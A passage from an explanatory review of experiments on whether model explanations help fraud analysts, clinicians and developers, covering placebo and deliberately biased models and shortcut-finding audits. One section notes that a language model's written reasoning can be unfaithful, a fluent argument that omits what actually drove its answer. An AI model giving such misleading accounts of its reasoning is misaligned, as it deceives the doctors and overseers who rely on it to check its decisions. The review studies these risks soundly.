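| Payment data only | 9.5 | 79.2 | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9 | 51.3 | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7 | 67.3 | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0 | 65.6 | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% |
| With LIME | 11.6 | 57.7 | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% |
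| With random explanations | 9.0 | 56.3 | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% |
| With irrelevant explanations | 9.7 | 62.2 | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% |

The score alone made analysts significantly faster and more accurate, and they escalated less than half as many payments, but it didn't significantly reduce regret. Analysts caught about the same share of frauds with the score as without it, so nearly all of the gain in accuracy came from declining fewer legitimate payments, an error that costs less than missing a fraud.

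Adding explanations to the score did not significantly change regret or accuracy. Analysts were significantly slower with TreeSHAP (p = 0.01) and TreeInterpreter (p = 0.03) than with the score alone, but not with LIME. They were also slower with irrelevant explanations, but this difference was significant only at the 10% level (p = 0.08). Regret with random explanations was 9.0%, lower than with any of the three real methods, but these differences could be due to chance.

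LIME had the highest accuracy and also the highest regret. If all payments had been worth the same, its error rates would have produced a regret of 9% to 10%, so its mistakes seem to have been on larger payments. Approving every payment would have been 85% accurate, and no arm reached that, so accuracy means little at this fraud rate.

Much of the variation in time comes from escalations. Without the 600 seconds added for each escalation, decisions took about 44 seconds with the data only, 38 with the score, 48 with TreeSHAP and 49 with random explanations. The score saved only about 6 seconds of an analyst's own time, and the other 22 seconds saved came from fewer escalations. Compared with the score, TreeSHAP added about 10 seconds of reading and checking, and another 6 from escalating about five more payments out of 500.

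### Why the conclusions differ

Neither study found that explanations significantly improved accuracy over the score alone. The results differed most clearly for the score itself, which lowered accuracy by 11 points in the first experiment and raised it by almost 6 in the second. Explanations looked useful in 2021 because the comparison arm had done so badly.

The analysts must have behaved differently in the second experiment, because the arithmetic effect of the new measure and the lower fraud rate cannot explain the reversal. If the analysts' error rates from 2021 had stayed the same at a 15% fraud rate, with every payment worth the same, regret would have been about 14% with the score alone and between 11% and 13% with explanations, so explanations would still have appeared to help. With the score alone, the analysts caught 25% of frauds in the first experiment and 49% in the second.

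Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the 50% fraud rate may have impaired the analysts' decisions. People who expect most payments to be legitimate may approve too many when half are fraudulent. The option to escalate also let analysts refer some difficult payments instead of deciding on them. But neither change explains why the score lowered accuracy in the first experiment, because the analysts who saw the score and those who saw only the payment data faced the same fraud rate, and neither group could escalate.

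Chance may have played a part, because the score arm in 2021 had only 200 payments. Jesus and colleagues also compared the three analysts on a small set of payments that all of them reviewed. The analysts agreed no more often than chance would predict when they saw the score, but much more often when they saw only the data. The second experiment is the better guide to this retailer's work because it reproduced the real job more closely and had larger arms, but it changed too many things at once to show which mattered.

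### Confidence without better decisions

In the second experiment, analysts said they were sure of 12% of their decisions with the data alone and 24% with the score. With explanations, this rose to 27% for TreeSHAP (not a significant increase), 33% for TreeInterpreter and 36% for LIME. Analysts also rated the information they were given more highly. But they did not escalate significantly fewer payments, as they might have if they had really needed less help.

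The placebo arms help to explain the extra confidence. When the explanations were random or irrelevant, the analysts were about as confident as with the score alone, and they rated the information as worse than the payment data by itself, although they still had all of that data. They could therefore tell sensible reasons from nonsense. This did not improve their decisions, probably because a sensible reason can accompany a wrong score. For example, a delivery address far from the billing address is a plausible sign of fraud, but it also fits an honest customer sending a present. An analyst who sees a reason she would have used herself becomes more confident without learning anything new about whether the payment is fraudulent.

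Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the model picks up the same signals in the data that the analysts already use. If so, its score can save them time without helping them catch more fraud. Analysts also see only payments that score between 500 and 617, so the score is little help in telling which of them are riskier. An explanation of such a score may not clearly suggest either fraud or a legitimate payment. Explanations might be more useful where people act on very high scores, such as when a city decides which homes to inspect first for lead.

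In interviews after the experiment, the analysts described using the explanations in different ways. One said the explanations could point to parts of the data worth a closer look. Another ignored them when they made no sense, and a third read them carefully and double-checked them. *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026) describes the same habit among crime analysts, who often checked AI suggestions against traditional behavioural analysis. Such checking is sensible when a tool is new, but it uses up the time that explanations are supposed to save. The fraud analysts wanted to know how accurate earlier explanations had been, and suggested using explanations to group the important details together on the screen.

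### How far the result reaches

The three analysts were the partner organisation's entire staff for this work, so the study describes that team well but provides little evidence about fraud analysts elsewhere. Their speeds differed considerably, but a statistical analysis that allowed for differences between analysts still found that TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed them down.

The order of the arms is a more serious problem. All three analysts first worked with the data alone, then with the score, and then with each kind of explanation in turn, starting with TreeSHAP and ending with the placebos. Any effect of practice, boredom or fatigue is therefore mixed with the effect of the explanations. The share of payments they approved rose from 72% with the data alone to 81% with the score and about 86% in the placebo arms. Analysts who gradually became more lenient would produce this pattern,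 and would catch fewer frauds in the later arms, even if the explanations had no effect. Growing leniency cannot easily account for the rise in confidence, however, because confidence fell again in the placebo arms.

The cost parameters were estimates, so the researchers recalculated regret with many other values. They varied the cost of a missed fraud from one to six times the payment, the chance of losing a blocked customer from 0 to 20%, and the value of future purchases from nothing to five times the payment. No combination produced a significant difference in regret between arms. The choice of parameters is therefore unlikely to have hidden a large effect, but the recalculation does not make the estimates of regret more precise.

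At a fraud rate of 15%, an arm of 500 payments contains only about 75 frauds. The analysts caught 49% of the frauds with the score alone and 38% with TreeSHAP. The 95% interval for this difference runs from roughly 27 points worse with TreeSHAP to 5 points better. The study provides no evidence that explanations help analysts catch fraud. The explanations could have done real harm, but the study was too small to confirm it.

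It could also have missed a small but worthwhile benefit. For $100 payments, cutting regret by one percentage point is worth $3.40 in revenue per payment reviewed. The 16 seconds added by TreeSHAP would cost 16 cents at a hypothetical wage of $36 an hour. Cutting regret by a twentieth of a point would cover that cost, but no experiment of this size could detect such a small change. The added time is therefore a weaker argument against explanations than it first appears, unless analysts are so busy that spending longer on one payment means leaving another unchecked.

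The analysts also spent only a short time with each kind of explanation and got no feedback on their decisions. In their normal work, they regularly hear how well they are doing and which payments they got wrong, and with the same feedback they might learn which explanations to trust. One analyst found the experiment less stressful than live work, and some apparently checked the explanations more thoroughly than they would have on the job, which may have exaggerated the delay.

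### Studies since 2022

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with a similar outcome. In it, 37 people completed 3,735 reviews of real card payments and of cases from four public datasets on subjects such as credit and maternal health. They always saw the model's score, either without an explanation or with one of eight versions of SHAP attributions. SHAP calculates how much a feature contributed by replacing its value, and the versions differ in the replacement they use, for example a fixed average or values from other cases.

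No version reliably improved accuracy. Depending on the version, the odds of a correct decision were 0.76 to 1.19 times the odds without an explanation. People who are right 80% of the time without an explanation would be right 75% to 83% of the time with one. Given the margins of error, the explanations could have modestly helped or harmed accuracy. Three versions clearly raised confidence, increasing the odds of a higher rating by about 50% to 60%. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that this could encourage people to rely too much on the model, though higher confidence alone doesn't establish that they do.

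The experiment supports the earlier finding but is not an independent replication, because Feedzai researchers took part again and two of them, Jesus and Bizarro, had worked on both earlier studies. Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts. The experiment also took place in a controlled setting, so the results do not show how explanations affect live reviews over months of use.

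By contrast, *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) found that financial regulators benefited from a system that looks for companies' exaggerated claims about their use of AI. Fourteen regulatory analysts worked either with their standard tools alone or also with the system's evidence reports. Those with the reports detected 28.3 percentage points more of the true cases and finished 43.1% faster, without a significant change in false alarms. These gains may come partly from the system's verdicts rather than from the evidence behind them. The reports also identified the particular claims at issue, which the analysts found more useful than a verdict on the whole document. Such reports can save analysts the work of searching for evidence, which a list of reasons for a fraud score may not do.

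Some newer fraud tools turn feature attributions into prose. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for finding money mules, people who pass stolen money through their own accounts. TreeSHAP scores 280 features for each suspicious customer, and a language model writes a short explanation based on the ten highest-scoring. Experts periodically rate the quality of these explanations, which can expose unsupported claims. But high ratings don't guarantee better fraud detection, since the retailer's analysts rated the information more highly when they had real explanations but caught no more fraud.

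## Diagnosing hospital patients with AI advice

The fraud analysts grew more confident when they saw explanations but did not make better decisions. In hospitals, doctors and regulators hope that seeing the reasons behind an AI's advice will help doctors accept it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of their models as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it.

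Heat maps have mostly not helped doctors as much as hoped. They may raise accuracy by one to three percentage points when the AI is reliable, but they do little to protect doctors from its mistakes. In a recent experiment, written reasoning from a language model raised accuracy more, although much of its advantage over a diagnosis alone probably came from the AI being right more often.

### Deliberately biased advice

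Jabbour and colleagues published the most direct test in *JAMA* in 2023. They built a fault into the AI, so they knew when it was unreliable. In 13 US states, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants each reviewed nine vignettes (short case descriptions) of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each vignette included the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinicians made three assessments per vignette, judging separately whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

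According to The Hospitalist, the first two vignettes had no AI advice and were used to measure the clinicians' baseline accuracy. The next six came with a model's predictions, and the last came with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Three of the six AI vignettes used systematically biased models, according to a summary by the Patient Safety Network of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the predictions with heat maps and 231 to see the predictions alone.

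One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. The researchers had trained it to predict age from X-rays but presented its output to the clinicians as a prediction of pneumonia. Its heat maps highlighted the collarbones, chest bones and vertebrae, where low bone density is a sign of age but has no bearing on pneumonia, a lung disease.

| What clinicians saw | Change from baseline, in percentage points | Approximate accuracy |
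|---|---|---|
| No AI (baseline) | – | 73% |
| Standard model, prediction only | +2.9 | 76% |
| Standard model, prediction and heat map | +4.4 | 77% |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 | 62% |
| Biased model, prediction and heat map | −9.1 | 64% |

Biased advice did about four times as much harm as standard advice did good. Most of the harm came from clinicians accepting diagnoses of diseases their patients did not have, which lowered specificity (the share of patients without a disease whom clinicians correctly judge to be free of it). The heat maps did little to prevent this. Jabbour and colleagues reported a recovery of 2.3 points (the rounded figures in the table give 2.2), which was not statistically significant.

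Even a small recovery could matter if it were real. Suppose a hospital's model sometimes performs like the standard one and sometimes like the biased one. With predictions alone, clinicians would be better off without the AI once biased advice made up more than about 20% of cases. With heat maps, that limit would rise to about 33%. But this calculation assumes both small differences are real, and both could be due to chance. Each group made only about 2,000 assessments with each type of model, too few to distinguish a 1.5-point gain with the standard model from no gain. The results also don't rule out a recovery of around five points with the biased models, which would still leave clinicians well below their unaided accuracy.

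The comparison between the two groups is sound because the researchers assigned clinicians to them at random. The comparisons with the baseline are a little weaker because the vignettes without AI always came first, and clinicians may have improved with practice or grown tired. The participants were also younger than average and completed a web survey rather than seeing patients. They were the clinicians who decide on treatment, and other specialists might have understood the heat maps better.

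### Why clinicians missed an obvious fault

Jabbour and colleagues chose explanations they considered obvious and expected clinicians to notice that the model was behaving incorrectly. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the result was a surprise. To benefit from a heat map, a clinician must first recognize that highlighted bones mean the model isn't using the lungs, and then decide to give its prediction little weight. Someone who rarely sees heat maps may not know what a normal one looks like, or may assume that the model has detected something in the bones that people overlook.

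The doctor also has to look at the explanation. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations*, recorded where doctors looked while they treated six simulated intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctors could examine a mannequin and the patient's data before prescribing fluid and a drug to raise blood pressure for the next hour. Some of the AI's recommendations were unsafe, yet the doctors paid no more attention to the explanations in those cases, according to the review by Ud Din and colleagues. A doctor who doesn't suspect a problem has little reason to study the explanation, so it can't be relied on to alert her to unsafe advice.

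Radiologists also seem to rely too much on incorrect AI suggestions. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Neither heat maps alone nor heat maps with numerical scores reduced this overreliance. The researchers had designed these explanations by hand, so a poor method of computing them cannot explain the result.

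The biased model's maps did contain enough information to reveal its bias. They may be more useful to the model's developers than to clinicians. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* points out that engineers use explanations for debugging.

### Small gains from explaining reliable advice

Jin and colleagues (2024) tested saliency maps, or heat maps, with 35 neurosurgeons, who graded gliomas, a type of brain tumour, from 25 MRI scans. The surgeons judged each scan first alone, then with the AI's prediction, and finally with both the prediction and a saliency map. The maps came from SmoothGrad, which averages the saliency maps of several noisy copies of an image to remove speckle. Ud Din and colleagues report that accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the prediction and map. Only the first increase was statistically significant.

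Of the decisions that surgeons changed after seeing the maps, 31% were changes for the worse. We can use this figure to estimate how often surgeons changed their decisions. If every surgeon read all 25 scans, there were 875 readings, and a gain of 0.8 points means seven more correct readings. If each change turned a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse, there were about 18 changes, roughly 12 or 13 for the better and five or six for the worse. On these assumptions, surgeons kept their original answer in about 98% of the readings.

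The fixed order of the steps may have made the maps look less useful than they are. Surgeons had already given two answers for the same scan before they saw a map, and people are often reluctant to revise an answer they have just given. But another look at a scan can also improve a judgement without a map, which would make the maps look more useful. The experiment therefore gives only a rough idea of how much a saliency map helps a specialist who already has the AI's answer, but the benefit appears to be very small.

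A study of skin cancer found a larger benefit. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed cases with an AI's predictions alone and with both predictions and explanations. Adding explanations raised their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity (the share of melanomas they recognized) and specificity, from 79.9% to 82.7%, a statistically significant increase. With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same.

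The three studies found broadly consistent gains from explanations: 1.5 points for hospital clinicians using the standard model, 0.8 for neurosurgeons and 2.8 for dermatologists. Gains of this size could be worthwhile if they held up in practice, because showing explanations costs a hospital little. But most of the advice behind these averages was correct, so they do not measure overreliance.

### How strong the wider evidence is

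The review by Ud Din and colleagues initially seems more encouraging. Of the 34 studies that explicitly measured the effect on clinicians' decisions, 23 reported a positive effect, six had mixed results, four found no effect and one found a negative effect.

This count overstates the value of explanations because some of the studies, like the Prescience study, compared having both AI advice and explanations with having no AI at all. Ud Din and colleagues list the neurosurgeon study's rise from 82.5% to 88.5% among the positive results, although they also report that the saliency maps made no significant difference once surgeons had the prediction.

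Most of the studies were also small. The median number of clinicians was ten, and 33 of the 51 studies had ten or fewer. Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias and about 60% as having a high risk. They automatically gave a high-risk rating to any study with fewer than ten clinicians, a threshold they admit is somewhat arbitrary. Even a study with a low risk of bias may provide little evidence about medical decisions. One of the eight was a survey of clinicians' opinions, and another tested 118 people who were not medical experts. The review does not include Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, which had nearly four times as many participants as the largest study it covers.

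Evidence on overreliance is especially thin. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations made clinicians more or less likely to accept wrong predictions. Two found an improvement, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the two studies that found harm, ten clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time even though researchers had deliberately included wrong predictions. In the other, 28 clinicians assessing breast cancer became less accurate as the explanations grew more detailed. The study with mixed results found that explanations increased confidence in both correct and incorrect predictions.

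Both studies that found an improvement changed how clinicians used the AI. In one, clinicians saw arguments for and against a diagnosis. In the other, they saw similar past cases instead of a heat map, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Ud Din and colleagues think these formats help because clinicians must compare alternatives rather than look at a highlighted region. This is plausible, since an argument against the AI's answer gives a doctor a reason to doubt it, which a heat map may not do. But the studies included only 10 and 16 clinicians.

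Studies of real hospital work have produced conflicting results. During the covid-19 pandemic, 45 emergency physicians did not change their diagnoses when they received an AI's predictions and heat maps for chest X-rays while treating patients. In another study, clinicians at three centres made significantly better diagnoses when they used an explainable system to grade narrowing of the carotid arteries, which supply the brain. The first result suggests that advice sometimes doesn't influence busy doctors at all, in which case the quality of its explanation hardly matters.

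### Written reasoning from a language model

A language model can give its reasons in the terms a doctor would use. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks et al., 2026) tested whether such explanations help radiologists. The study recruited 101 radiologists in the United States, with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, for a total of 2,020 assessments. As they would in practice, the radiologists typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

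The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. A control group of 24 had no AI advice, and the other three groups each saw a different kind of advice from GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. A group of 24 saw a single diagnosis with little or no justification. A group of 30 saw a differential diagnosis, which listed five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood with a brief reason for each. The last group, of 23, saw step-by-step reasoning, known as chain of thought, that led to one diagnosis. The researchers did not correct any errors in the advice.

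The group with step-by-step reasoning was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group, which had no AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). It was 7.2 points more accurate than the group with a bare diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points more accurate than the group with the list (3.2 to 16.3). The groups with the bare diagnosis and the list were not significantly more accurate than the control group.

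These gains are much larger than any from heat maps. Length alone can't explain them, because the lists were slightly longer than the reasoning (about 209 words against 189) and helped much less. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the AI's errors, but their data on how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the AI support a different conclusion.

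| Format of the advice | Cases the AI got right, out of 20 | Agreement with right diagnoses: sound explanation / faulty explanation | Agreement with wrong diagnoses: sound explanation / faulty explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 15 | 90.1% / 81.2% | 25.0% / 30.6% |
| List of five | 13 (first on the list) | 87.7% / 75.0% | 63.3% / 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 16 | 90.8% / 94.0% | no such cases / 30.4% |

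Step-by-step reasoning clearly led to less overreliance than a list of five possible diagnoses did. Radiologists given the list often adopted a wrong first suggestion, even though the correct diagnosis was second in three of the seven cases where the first was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of other possibilities.

However, the reasoning did not help radiologists reject wrong advice. They agreed with the AI's wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time when they saw the reasoning and 28% when they saw only the diagnosis. They also accepted correct diagnoses at least as often when the reasoning was faulty as when it was sound. If they had been checking the reasoning step by step, its faults should have made them more hesitant.

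### The AI's accuracy differed between formats

GPT-4 was right in 16 of 20 cases (80%) when asked to reason step by step and in 15 (75%) when asked for only a diagnosis. This one-case difference could easily be due to chance, so it may not mean that step-by-step reasoning makes GPT-4 more accurate. It still affected the experiment, because every radiologist in a group saw the same advice.

The published percentages and group sizes let us estimate how much this mattered. On average, radiologists agreed with a correct AI diagnosis about 89% of the time when they saw it without its reasoning and 92% when they saw the reasoning. Cases with correct advice contributed 0.75 × 89 = 67 points to the first group's accuracy and 0.80 × 92 = 74 points to the second's. That difference of about 7 points accounts for essentially the whole 7.2-point advantage. Roughly four points came from the AI's extra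 correct answer, three from more frequent agreement with correct answers, and almost none from better correction of wrong answers.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove the effect of the AI's accuracy in two ways. In a statistical model that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning still had about 1.7 times the odds of a correct answer compared with those who saw only a diagnosis (95% interval 1.1 to 2.5). This would raise accuracy from 89% to about 93%. When the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, in both diagnosis and explanation, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect.

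They object that the second analysis discards the cases in which AI support made the most difference. This is fair, and having fewer cases also makes a real effect harder to detect. But in the discarded cases, some radiologists received better advice than others, so a difference between the groups there does not show that the reasoning itself helped. An experiment could settle the question by giving every group the same diagnoses and varying only the accompanying text.

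The groups may also have differed in skill. Each had only 23 or 24 radiologists, so a few strong ones could shift the average, and no one measured their accuracy without AI beforehand, whereas Jabbour and colleagues had done so. After adjustment for experience and similar characteristics, the advantage of step-by-step advice over a diagnosis alone was no longer significant at the 5% level. There is fairly strong evidence that step-by-step advice improves on having no AI, but much weaker evidence that the reasoning adds something to the diagnosis.

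No group of radiologists performed as well as GPT-4 alone. A radiologist who copied every step-by-step diagnosis would have been right in 80% of cases, which is better than her group's average. Radiologists could therefore have been more accurate just by agreeing with GPT-4 more often.

### An argument is different from a readout

A saliency map and a language model's written reasoning may both count as explanations, but they are produced differently. Software calculates a saliency map from the network's internal values, so the map describes the computation that produced the prediction, though it may be misleading. A language model's reasoning is more output from the same model. It may describe how the model reached its diagnosis, or it may be a plausible argument for a diagnosis the model reached in some other way.

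Writing out the steps can change a language model's final answer, because the model takes the words it has already written as input when it produces the next ones. But the written steps may not mention everything that affected the answer. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge research showing that such explanations can be unfaithful to a model's decision and are then of little help in verifying its reasoning.

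An unfaithful argument can still be useful to a radiologist. If the model writes that a bowel loop is compressed between two arteries, she can check this on the scan, as she would check a colleague's argument without knowing how the colleague thought of it. But she can't safely conclude that the model relied on the compression. A language model with a bias like the age-based pneumonia model's might write a fluent paragraph about shadows in the lungs and never mention the patient's age. The heat map at least made the pneumonia model's bias visible, though most clinicians did not act on it.

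### Faulty reasons for insulin doses

Doctors also use AI advice to choose treatments. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations with eight clinicians who chose insulin doses for 40 cases of type 2 diabetes. The clinicians first chose a dose alone, then with an AI's recommended dose, and finally with the recommendation and an explanation, with at least a week between steps. The explanation listed the factors that had raised or lowered the recommended dose, including pairs that acted together, such as a recent insulin dose and the blood glucose that followed. Three diabetes specialists set a reference dose for each case.

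| What clinicians saw | Average error, in units of insulin | Confidence, from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient data only | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| With the AI's dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| With the dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

The full system significantly reduced the error compared with no AI, mainly for the four junior clinicians. But neither the AI's dose nor the explanation produced a significant improvement on its own, so the study does not show which of them helped. The clinicians also saw the same cases three times in the same order and may have improved with repetition.

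In ten further cases, He and colleagues kept the AI's dose but secretly shuffled the factors in its explanation and their contributions. Experts checked that none of the shuffled explanations happened to make medical sense. These faulty explanations weakened the system's benefit and in some cases reversed it, especially for junior clinicians, whereas nonsensical explanations had no clear effect on regret in the fraud experiment. The content of an explanation can evidently matter to an inexperienced doctor. However, the researchers measured the benefit with a score that combined accuracy and confidence, so part of the decline may reflect justified doubt rather than worse doses.

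The test also did not show what happens when a sensible explanation accompanies a wrong dose, which is the more dangerous combination. He and colleagues may have made this more likely by constraining their explanations to agree with medical knowledge, after three experts objected to items that did not. In one case, a patient's insulin before lunch had been cut from 6 units to 3, and his blood glucose after lunch rose. According to the original explanation, this had lowered the recommended dose, when it should have raised it. The constraint reversed this explanation but did not change the model that recommended the dose.

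The change was a correction if the original explanation had misdescribed the model, but it concealed a dangerous fault if the model responded to rising glucose in the wrong direction. Agreement with experts cannot show which of these happened. The share of items that experts judged fully correct rose from 52.5% to 74.3%, but this measures how reasonable the explanations looked, not how accurately they described the model.

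### What happens to patients

All of these experiments measured clinicians' answers, but a corrected diagnosis helps a patient only if it changes the treatment in time. Ud Din and colleagues found that patient outcomes were "notably absent" from the studies they reviewed. They also found no study that followed clinicians over a long period to see whether they learned when to trust the explanations, stopped reading them or lost skill.

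Studies of whole AI systems can measure what happens to patients. The Hospitalist summarizes a study by Gallo and colleagues of a model that warned staff when a hospital patient was likely to deteriorate. The study compared patients just above the risk score that triggers a warning with patients just below it, who should be similar in most other ways. The warnings reduced the risk of an escalation in care by 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1) but did not reduce deaths. The warnings also started a joint response by a nurse and a physician, so the study could not isolate the effect of the model, let alone the effect of explaining its predictions.

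None of the trials described here isolates the effect of explanations on patients' health. A hospital could isolate it by sending the same warnings to all its wards and randomly choosing which wards also receive the reasons for them. This design would avoid the ethical problem of withholding useful warnings from some patients. The trial would need many patients, however, because explanations have changed diagnostic accuracy by only a few percentage points, and only some of the changed diagnoses would affect a patient's recovery.

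## Finding faults in medical models before they are used

Explanations that do little to help doctors treating patients may still help the people who decide whether to deploy, repair or reject a model. Interpretability tools have helped these people most when a pattern was easy to recognise as wrong or when they already suspected a particular fault. The tools have performed much worse in experiments where people didn't know what to look for.

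### A model that treated asthma as good news

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. A less accurate system learned readable rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

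The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. But the model was meant to help decide who needed a hospital bed. A hospital that sent asthma patients home because of their low risk scores would have withdrawn the treatment that had lowered those scores.

The researchers were certain that the neural networks had learned the same pattern from the same data. They knew several ways to correct it, such as removing asthma from the data, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for instance, might also receive aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. They therefore chose logistic regression, a simple model with one weight per feature, because anyone could see and change the weight for asthma.

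In this documented case, readability changed a decision about deployment. The decision meant accepting lower predictive performance. On one dataset, the neural networks' AUC was 0.86 and logistic regression's was 0.77, though on another the gap was only about 0.02. The medical reasons for the choice are convincing, but Caruana and colleagues give no figures on whether patients fared better because of it.

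### Reading and repairing an additive model

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the second of these datasets, which covers 14,199 patients, with a generalized additive model. This kind of model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

log-odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + terms for a few pairs of features

Log-odds are another way of writing a probability, where 0 means 50% and −2.2 means about 10%. Developers can plot each term as a graph and see what the model adds for every value. The age graph, for example, adds about −0.25 for patients under 50 and +0.35 for patients aged 86. Being 86 therefore raises the risk of an otherwise average patient from 10% to about 14%. The full GA2M model had 46 features and 10 pairs of features, so a doctor could inspect all of it in 56 graphs.

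One graph showed that asthma lowered the predicted risk. Developers can delete that graph or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. The term behind each graph averages zero over the training patients, so deleting it does not shift the average prediction. Dropping asthma from the data and retraining would be less reliable, because related features such as wheezing could take over part of its effect.

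The graphs also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that earlier and more aggressive care was again the cause, but left this for further investigation. According to the conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the 1990s rule learner had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so the original team did not know about those patterns.

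Ordinary testing would not have revealed any of this. The test patients had received the same care as the training patients, so a model that rates asthma patients as safe predicts their deaths correctly. In his slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) points out that learning such patterns raises a model's test accuracy. He considers the unrepaired model good for a health insurer, which presumably wants to know what happens under usual care, but unfit for treatment decisions. Someone with medical knowledge has to decide how far to raise the asthma score, because the data contain little about asthma patients who went without intensive care.

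### Shortcuts in chest X-ray models

In 2020, many research groups reported neural networks that detected covid-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. Several had taken their positive images from one source and negative images from another. A network could then use any difference between the sources, such as the style of lettering on the images, as a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the label in the data but has no medical connection to the disease.

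DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way, using positive images from publications and websites and negative images from a single US hospital. The networks lost half of their predictive performance when tested on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Valencia images, where positives and negatives came from the same region, also did badly elsewhere. Neither simpler models nor stricter labels eliminated the drop in performance.

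Saliency maps suggested why, often highlighting the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, as well as image edges and the diaphragm. The researchers also trained a generative network to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. The network changed the lungs, as it should have, but also frequently added or removed the letters.

They then tested the suspicion by editing images. In one test, they swapped the letters between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted log-odds of covid-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. The published significance levels imply that only four of these raised the negative image's score more than the letters did, and none lowered the positive image's score as much. Moving a patient's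 shoulders to the top corners of an image also raised the score sharply.

The poor results in Spain were already enough to reject these networks. The maps showed a likely cause, and the edits confirmed it. Developers can address that cause by collecting positive and negative images from the same hospitals and processing them the same way.

Testing a model on outside data can miss a shortcut that also works there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex in images from both sources. If one sex tested positive more often in both, a model could use sex to predict the test result, and its score would not drop on the outside data. They conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of disease. This conclusion is less certain than their other findings, because they showed that such shortcuts were available but did not measure how much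 of the remaining performance depended on them.

### Asking dermatologists what changed

A saliency map shows which region of an image affected the output, but not which property of that region, such as colour or texture, was responsible. A counterfactual image can show the property. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging* (2025) defines a counterfactual image as an artificial image with minimal, realistic changes that make the classifier change its answer.

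In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used such images to audit classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes. A generative model produced the images, and medical experts interpreted the differences. According to Stanford HAI, the audit covered five classifiers, including some in commercial use by consumers. The University of Washington MSTP reported in *New Paper in Nature Biomedical Engineering* (2024) that the classifiers relied on many features dermatologists trust, such as pigmentation patterns, but sometimes also on medically irrelevant ones.

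Counterfactual images are better evidence than heat maps because they change the image and the classifier's answer changes with it. However, a generator may alter several properties at once, so an auditor who suspects one of them has to change it alone, as DeGrave, Janizek and Lee did with the letters. The developer still has to find out how often the irrelevant cue leads to a wrong diagnosis before deciding whether to reject the classifier. Researchers have since extended the technique to other fields, including pathology (Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues, 2026, *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*).

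### Tests with planted faults

Nobody knows how many faults the investigators of these real models missed. Researchers can count misses if they plant the faults themselves.

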